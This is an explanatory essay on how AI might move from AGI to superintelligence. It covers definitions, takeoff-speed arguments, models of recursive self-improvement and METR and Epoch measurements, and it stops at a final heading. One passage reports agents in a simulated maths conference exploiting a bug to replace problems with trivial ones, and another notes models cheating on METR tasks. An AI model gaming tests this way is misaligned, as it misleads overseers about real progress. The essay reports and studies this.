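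Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could do these calculations. Even in theory, it gets the highest reward only on average, so another agent could beat it in a particular environment. AIXI also can't include itself among its hypotheses, because it considers only computable worlds. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this problem.

AIXI shows how much room there is above human level in principle, but it is much less useful for predicting real systems. Programs that approximate AIXI by brute force need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in score, but a better method might need far less.

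### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow at the same time:

1. **Scaling.** Developers use more computing and data to train larger models. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these raise "effective compute" by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year, which they round down to ten.
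2. **New methods.** Researchers replace today's way of training models with a better one. This is the hardest route to forecast.
3. **Groups of agents.** Many AGIs divide up work and form something like a company or a market. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of managers.
4. **Recursive self-improvement.** AI helps to build better AI by improving its code and hardware, by producing knowledge and training data for its successors, or by specialising and reinvesting the resources this saves.

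The third route could lead to ASI even if no single system ever became much cleverer than a person. The main uncertainty is whether copies of one model gain anything from working together beyond doing more at once, as human groups do from their members' different skills. Bratton and colleagues expect AI to follow this social route, and compare it with the origin of multicellular life and human cultural evolution.

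Genewein's November essay keeps the same four routes and also discusses "cognitive industrialization", in which AI makes some mental work a cheap commodity. According to the November revision of the report, better hardware and algorithms should cut the computing cost of a fixed AI job to a quarter or less each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Even if the best models stopped improving, almost anyone might eventually afford work that only a large company can pay for now.

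In June, arxiviq's summary of *From AGI to ASI* counted six obstacles to the transition. The revised report lists seven.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | developers run out of good new material for training | simulations, and data that AI produces through practice |
| Money and resources | investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | income from AI, more efficient methods |
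| Limits of neural networks | today's methods turn out to be inadequate even for AGI | new methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | each advance takes more effort than the last | large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | learning from raw data and experiments, or working in groups |
| Evaluation | nobody has a fast, reliable test of general ability above the human level | tests that AI helps to create, open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
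| Deliberate slowdown | accidents, misuse or public anger lead governments to limit development | commercial and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these obstacles will matter, but some look less serious than others. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI could do the research and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers could grow 18-fold in about 15 months. More AI researchers would help only with the thinking, though, because someone would still have to run the experiments.

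The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with all of it limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model would derive general relativity. That seems plausible, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

One case study already provides evidence of the evaluation problem. A group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. To anyone looking only at the scores, the group would have appeared to be making rapid progress. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

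### What a superintelligence could not do

An ASI would still have to obey the laws of physics. It couldn't send information faster than light, and physics also limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how little energy the computation can use. It would have to wait for some experiments, because a computer can't simulate an economy or a living body precisely enough. Building things would take time and materials, and imperfect measurements would limit its forecasts. It also couldn't identify every program that never stops, because logic rules out any general method for doing so.

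We can rarely tell from such limits on computing whether a particular achievement is possible. Proving the best move in every chess position would take more computing than even very advanced machines could supply, yet ordinary chess programs easily beat the world champion by using approximations. Similarly, the limits don't show whether an ASI could cure ageing. Genewein and colleagues are careful not to promise that it could. In *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, fasterplease suspected from their disclaimer that they may think such feats possible.

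### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

We can test the definitions against three recent proofs. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that on 18 October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

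On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) explains that Claude constructed a counterexample, so the answer is no. Computers have checked all three proofs.

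On these problems, AI did better than every mathematician who had tried, so it meets Bostrom's standard and DeepMind's within part of one field. It may also meet the standard there in *From AGI to ASI*, which compares AI with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. Mathematicians had 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they never made a coordinated effort of that size, so we can't be sure that such a group would have failed. Claude could also draw on mathematics published after 2010, which the imaginary experts couldn't.

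None of this makes a system superintelligent, because all the definitions require similar results in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold for this reason. A model that can also write code and discuss history is much more general than either, but to count as superintelligent it still has to outperform people at those things.

The proofs also came from two companies' models, so we can't credit them all to one system. People contributed as well. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

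Mathematics also has two advantages that many other fields lack. A computer can check a finished proof, which makes evaluation much easier, and most proofs don't require physical experiments. Medicine has neither, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon AI will do superhuman work in medicine.

It is also unclear how original the proofs are. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues, in their revision completed shortly before the Riemann proof, placed AI's achievements mostly in the first two groups and suggested ASI may require the third. Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI could come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. The Riemann proof could be correct without containing a comparable new idea. Its first version ran to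 17 million lines of computer code, and a 76,000-line version followed within days, so judging its originality may take mathematicians longer than checking it did.

Genewein and colleagues point out that we might not recognise an ASI, but famous open problems could still help. Nobody can hire 20,000 experts for ten years to compare with each new model, but people have already put much of that effort into old problems without solving them. Researchers could choose long-standing problems from many fields in advance, including some that need experiments, and record how much help each system received. Solving most of them would be far better evidence of superintelligence than proving any number of theorems.

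### Superhuman effects before AGI

A system can probably have superhuman effects well before it satisfies the stricter definitions of AGI, because those definitions depend on its weaknesses as well as its strengths, while its effects may depend on only a few abilities. (The loosest definitions have been out of date since ChatGPT.) Genewein and colleagues cite AI that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, each of which could let a user gain unauthorized privileges on a computer. The AI didn't need to match people at office work to do this.

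A weakness limits what a system can achieve only if the job requires the missing ability and neither people nor other software can supply it. For example, Alpöge supplied some of the direction for the Riemann proof, and a harness can store notes for a model that forgets. But if the missing ability is hard to replace, such as handling delicate laboratory equipment, the system may achieve little despite great strength elsewhere.

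The size of the effect also depends on the field. A new theorem about waves may not change anyone's life for decades, but a list of flaws in widely used software is immediately useful to attackers and defenders. This difference grows when copies of a system are cheap to run, since a thousand copies of an uneven system can search a thousand programs at once.

### Intelligence without a single scale

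Some critics doubt that anything could be "above" human intelligence, because intelligence isn't one quantity. This is a fair objection to putting every system on a single scale. Genewein and colleagues themselves accept that two systems with the same universal intelligence score may be good at different things, and that real progress may be uneven.

We can compare two systems without a scale if one does better than the other at every task, because it then ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Definitions of ASI that require superhuman performance at virtually everything come close to this standard. They still leave some room for argument, because the few exceptions might be important.

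The objection is stronger for current systems. A model that is better than every mathematician at mathematics but worse than an ordinary office worker at office work has no definite distance from superintelligence, because the distance depends on how its abilities are combined into one measure, as with the ten-domain test of AGI.

### Intelligence and power

Another objection is that intelligence isn't power, which recalls Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power. An ASI could do little without access to the world, and even with access it would sometimes have to wait. For example, it would need to observe patients for ten years to confirm that a drug prevents an illness for that long, although better thinking might reduce the number of drugs that fail.

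This is a convincing reply to anyone who assumes that an ASI could do whatever it liked, but it is less reassuring about what would happen in practice. An ASI that could outperform a large corporation at persuasion, investment and software would have several ways to turn intelligence into power. Genewein and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to lead people to give AI more autonomy. How much power an ASI gained would depend on what people connected it to and how well they guarded everything else.

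The definition in *From AGI to ASI* also partly mixes intelligence with access to resources. Some tasks that large groups of experts do, such as developing a medicine, require laboratories and the authority to use them. A system without these would fail the comparison however intelligent it was, so anyone who applies the definition has to specify what resources the system and the experts each get.

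### Looser uses of the word

Companies have used "superintelligence" for much less demanding ideas. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", which would know each user well and help them pursue their goals. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI that would stay under human control and serve people. The words "personal" and "humanist" describe whom the AI would work for and how it should behave, not how capable it must be. Suleyman also wrote of "medical superintelligence", which is a contradiction if superintelligence has to be general.

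By late 2026, some executives were using "superintelligence" to mean AI of any kind. The Tom's Guide article *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk used it in place of "AI" on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls.

In September, President Trump told the United Nations that all United States documents would call AI "super intelligence". He complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He had earlier polled his followers on new names, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. Walker found it unclear whether he meant to refer to the existing concept of superintelligence. If officials adopted his wording, "super intelligence" would cover both a spam filter and a system that could outperform tens of thousands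 of experts, and any law about such a system would have to define it separately.

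## Gradual or sudden: the arguments

People will have more time to prepare for superintelligence, however it is defined, if AI reaches it gradually. They disagree about whether it will, partly because they mix up three things that could increase suddenly: the underlying ability of AI systems, their scores on particular tasks, and their effects on the world.

For example, the model behind the online shop's coding agent might make slightly fewer mistakes with every update, so its ability would rise smoothly. Its score on a test that counts only finished repairs might still jump from almost nothing to more than half within a few months. The shop might notice little until the owner lets the agent put its own repairs into use, which could change the business in a day without any change in the model.

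### Measuring a jump in time

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation". The group measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. A moderate one achieves 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and a large one achieves at least 100.

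The same method works in months. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every six months and has reached 8 hours.

1. Three months later, a new model completes tasks of 64 hours.
2. That is three doublings, which would have taken 18 months on the old trend.
3. Only three months have passed, so the model is 15 months early.

The answer depends on which trend we extend. A straight line through the previous six months, when the length rose from 4 hours to 8, predicts an increase of 8 hours a year. By that trend, the same model would be almost seven years early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group generally chose a linear or exponential trend and could start it at a recent change in the rate of progress. For example, if progress was flat until 1967 and then steep, the relevant trend might begin in 1967.

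The choice of units can also make steady progress look explosive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Expressing a jump as the number of years of progress it represents largely avoids this problem, because a year of progress in Elo is also a year of progress in odds, provided we draw the right trend on each scale.

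A jump of 15 months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. That minimum suits a search through centuries of technology, but it is too high for AI policy, because a model that arrived 15 months early could make a regulator's tests obsolete before they were finished.

### From Good to Christiano

The argument for a sudden rise begins with Good, who concluded in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an "intelligence explosion". That conclusion also requires an assumption about how much each machine can improve on the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the next improvement is 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but level off about 21% above the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that better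 designers need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about how the process would go. A book later collected their exchange, along with a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, an event the two called "foom". Hanson expected improvements to come from many organisations that trade with and learn from one another, so that the whole economy sped up and no single project got very far ahead.

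They disagreed partly about who would gain from each improvement. A laboratory's lead can grow if its new model mainly helps that laboratory, but if competitors can copy the improvement or buy access to the model, they speed up too. An explosion could therefore be fast for the world without giving anyone the kind of lead that Yudkowsky feared.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the dispute easier to settle. He asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in making itself more intelligent, and urged each side to draw the curve it had in mind. People could then check which curves history had already ruled out. The relevant history, according to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), includes human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. (MIRI is the later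 name of the Singularity Institute.)

Human evolution can be used to argue for either sudden or gradual progress in AI. Fairly modest changes to the brains of our ape ancestors eventually let people build cities and computers, which suggests that small improvements in intelligence can have enormous effects. But evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build such things. AI companies are trying to make each model more useful than the last, so they are less likely to miss a small improvement that would bring a large gain.

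In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual path on similar grounds. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version. By the time an extraordinarily capable AI arrived, its predecessors would have changed the world.

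Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts checked this test against history. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. A "slow" takeoff could therefore bring faster growth than governments have ever had to deal with, and its effects would begin earlier than in a takeoff where little changes until the final jump.

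AI Impacts asked whether a faster takeoff, by this definition, would be unprecedented. It looked for past doublings of world output that were not preceded by a complete doubling that took four times as long, and found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, so this is only weak evidence that growth can skip the slower doubling.

Total output can also jump while AI grows at a steady rate. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose AI at first produces $1 of every $1,000 of output, its output grows tenfold each year, and the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Total output is up 1% after one year and 10% after two, has doubled after three, and is 11 times its original size after four. World output would fail Christiano's test even though AI's growth rate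 never changed.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson avoided this problem by measuring takeoff as the time between when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it can automate all of them. This measures what AI could do, so slow adoption wouldn't hide a fast takeoff.

Christiano's argument is strongest where a slightly worse product is nearly as useful, and weaker where one missing part makes the whole useless. For example, nine digits of a ten-digit code won't open a lock. AI research itself could be the most important case of this kind, if improvements begin to produce further improvements only above a certain level of ability.

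### When improvements pay for more improvements

A standard economic model of research makes Yudkowsky's question about returns precise. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to a case where AI does all AI research. In the model, A is the level of AI software, such as how much work it gets from a given amount of computing, and E is research effort.

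1. Software improves at a rate proportional to E<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>.
2. λ is how strongly the speed of progress responds to the number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
3. β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff can keep up the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes that staff twice as long as the last.
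4. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A.
5. Putting A in place of E makes the rate of improvement proportional to A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.
6. Percentage growth is therefore proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. It speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the "returns to research effort", is greater than 1.

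When β is 1, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | about 30 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same as the last | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter than the last | nearly 6 years | nearly 8 years |
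| 2 | half as long as the last | just under 2 years | 2 years |

At r = 1.2 the model is mathematically explosive, but progress would take about seven years to become ten times as fast. At r = 2 the whole process would take less than two years. A government that knows only that r is above 1 therefore can't tell how long it has.

Nobody would notice r passing 1, either. At r = 0.99 each doubling takes about 0.7% longer than the last, and at r = 1.01 it takes about 0.7% less time. The two paths eventually diverge greatly, but no available measurement could tell them apart early on. The feedback loop has a real threshold, but for years a slightly worse version of the AI could still be almost as good, as Christiano would expect.

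Ord traces the endless doublings to an assumption that feedback is continuous, so they are not a prediction. In practice, a person or an AI has to build one system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. Only a finite number of cycles fit into any period unless they keep getting shorter, quickly enough and with no minimum length. Since training runs can take three months or more, a minimum seems very likely.

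Growth could still accelerate enormously with a fixed generation time, but each new system would have to be a bigger advance on the last. Progress would then look more abrupt to people who see only the finished models. Ord thinks it plausible that growth will speed up until the generation time can't get any shorter, continue at a very fast but steady rate, and then level off as AI approaches some limit.

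### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared software improvements with the number of research papers, a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

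Counting papers misses work that spills over from other fields. Modern language models, for example, rely on a technique that computer-vision researchers inspired. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, which measured research input by OpenAI's computing and staff from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by estimated shares of cost, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency tripled, which makes r about 0.96. This method also misses outside research, so neither result is secure enough to show whether r is above or below 1.

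Chan and colleagues used averages from the paper-counting method, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before it. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what initially took a year takes about five weeks.

At the original pace, those nine doublings would have taken about 40 months, so after 17 months AI would be roughly two years ahead of its old trend, without a discontinuity at any point. If the first doubling took 12 months instead, the same tenfold acceleration would take nearly four years.

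A λ of 1.40 is somewhat suspect because it means that doubling research effort more than doubles the speed of progress, while economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ at or below 1. If λ were 1, the tenfold acceleration would take almost two years with r unchanged, but with β unchanged, r would be about 0.99 and progress would not accelerate.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that if such an explosion occurs, there is about a 60% chance that it fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it fits in more than ten years of progress.

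Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that using a single variable, A, conflates two kinds of progress. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a given set of computers can run, and capability determines what share of research tasks those AI researchers can do. In the standard model, enough first-year students can replace the best researcher in the field, which seems wrong.

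If only efficiency improved, there would be many AI researchers, but tasks that only people can do would hold up progress. The same computing would be spread over more and more tasks if only capability improved. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

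An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The share rose from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten. The 49% is best read as a reflection of how little we can conclude from the available data. The model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training or experiments, and such shortages could make an explosion less likely.

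Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculated that sustaining an acceleration would require each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 works out to about 9% a point, which is below the required 15%. The staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may have been lower.

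This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, who modelled what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues studied a period when people still did much of it. They also expect the return to each point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore be lower than the return to the last few.

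### Whether computing power limits the feedback

The most serious objection to the simple model is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers with no more computing power than before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

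Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for roughly two-thirds of research spending. They show that if effort depends on computing and labour in proportion to their shares of that spending, doubling the number of researchers while computing stays fixed would raise effective effort by only about 26%. The value of r that matters for feedback would then be a third of the original, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and about 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

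That calculation assumes a particular trade-off between labour and computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this trade-off from data. In their baseline result, research labour can replace computing fairly easily, which would keep an explosion possible. Chan and colleagues say the available data support the opposite conclusion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

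Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether experiments must be large. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do this. But some improvements help only at large scale, so a small experiment would miss them. To find out how much scale matters, Ho and Whitfill recommend that a laboratory give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover.

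A loop can also run for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half of the computing, AI can at most double overall efficiency, even if it cuts the computing that one process needs to almost nothing. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. People who saw only its beginning could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

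The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at judging which research is worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. Software and mathematics might then change abruptly while most of the economy changed little.

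### How steady progress can look sudden

Scores can jump without any feedback loop, for the same reason that a modest gain in reasoning can turn a poor agent into a useful one. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 0.5% to about 60%. The table shows imaginary models, each of which makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

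| Model | Mistakes per step | Success on one step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | practically 0% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0.001% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| D | 5% | 95% | 8% |
| E | 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% |
| F | 1.25% | 98.75% | 53% |

Counting mistakes shows the same improvement from each model to the next, although the last column alone appears to show no progress until model D.

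Researchers have disagreed about "emergent abilities" in language models for much the same reason. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that are absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a definition under which performance is random until models reach a certain scale and then rises well above chance. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues' examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Other researchers warned that dangerous abilities might also appear in larger models with no sign of them in smaller ones.

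In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model can get steadily closer to right answers while its score stays at zero. When researchers instead measured the probability models gave to the correct text, they saw smooth improvement with scale.

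Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some apparent jumps come from how performance is scored, but not that all of them do. The 2026 study of multi-step reasoning found results consistent with a real phase transition, meaning a change in how a model works and not just in its score, but it tested too few model sizes to be sure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also defends the idea of phase transitions, and notes that GPT-3's performance on some tasks rose abruptly even though its error in predicting text fell smoothly.

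The word "emergent" also causes some confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent just because nobody trained the model for it. Such an ability could appear gradually. The paper also reports a suggestion that some apparent emergence comes from larger models getting predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt, together with extra training in following instructions.

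The best recent evidence concerns prediction. If an ability looks sudden only because scores near zero hide progress, a more sensitive test should reveal that progress in small models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests easier by giving models varying amounts of help. One method showed a model the first part of a worked solution, and another showed the whole solution with some words hidden. Small models that scored almost zero without help got some answers right with it, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help and with model size.

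They then used the small models to predict how a much larger model would score without hints on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For this forecast, they let a stronger model that could see the solutions influence the small models' choice of words. The small models were trained with at most a thousandth of the large model's computing, but the forecast came within 3 percentage points of the large model's actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with a tenth of the large model's computing improved it by only one point.

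Hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests of mathematics and general knowledge. This supports the view that much of the suddenness comes from measurement. But the method usually needs correct solutions as a source of hints, and it would be hard to use for an ability nobody had thought to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried it on long tasks for agents.

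Calling a jump a mirage can also make it sound less important than it is. The victim of a 50-step cyberattack cares whether the whole attack succeeds, not whether the attacker's success rate on each step rose smoothly. But a developer who tracked mistakes per step could have seen the danger coming while the success rate for the whole attack was still close to zero.

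## Gradual or sudden: the evidence so far

Task length, like mistakes per step, can show progress before a final score does. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, measures how long a task they can complete.

### Time horizons

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group produces the figure:

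1. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed.
2. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

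The figure describes how hard a task is, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Results also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which means they slightly more than tripled each year. An exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models with a larger set of tasks, and recent progress looked faster (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Metavert's *METR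 Benchmarking* gives a later METR estimate of a doubling every 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158), or about sevenfold a year.

According to the commentary, growth was likely to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This is reasonable because a company can quickly multiply its spending on one kind of training only while that spending is small.

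METR's tasks are now too short to check that forecast properly. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a statistical mistake. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

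Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds at 80% of 8-hour tasks and METR has no tasks longer than 16 hours. The table gives the time horizon implied by a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through only two results.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 65% | 28 hours |
| 70% | 48 hours |
| 75% | 226 hours |

A few runs could make the difference between the last two rows. METR fits its curve to far more data, but the estimate still becomes unstable when the crossing point lies beyond the longest tasks. Cheating adds to the problem. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

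The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

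That gap could exist even if AI were improving just as fast at real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 129 days, real work would follow the same curve about 21 months later. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the curve for tidy tasks won't reliably predict when AI can do a researcher's job.

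### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader index depends less on one set of tasks. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and a programming test called WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, used each to predict the following months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits the past, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

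On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared.

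The rate of progress jumped in 2024, which coincided with a known change in how companies trained and ran their models, and then looked roughly steady at the higher level. Progress may still be accelerating, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted individual measures almost as well. The three measures that sped up are also weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

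In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, breaking GPT-6 Astra's record of 169, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. At the earlier pace of about 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. Fable came out about two months after Astra, so it was only about two months early if Astra was on trend. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from the ordinary unevenness of release dates.

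Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether raising a score from 169 to 174 is as big an improvement as raising it from 129 to 134. Converting points into months is less useful for assessing a claim that progress has doubled in speed than for assessing a single jump, because points at the top of the scale might be easier to gain.

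### What the companies measured

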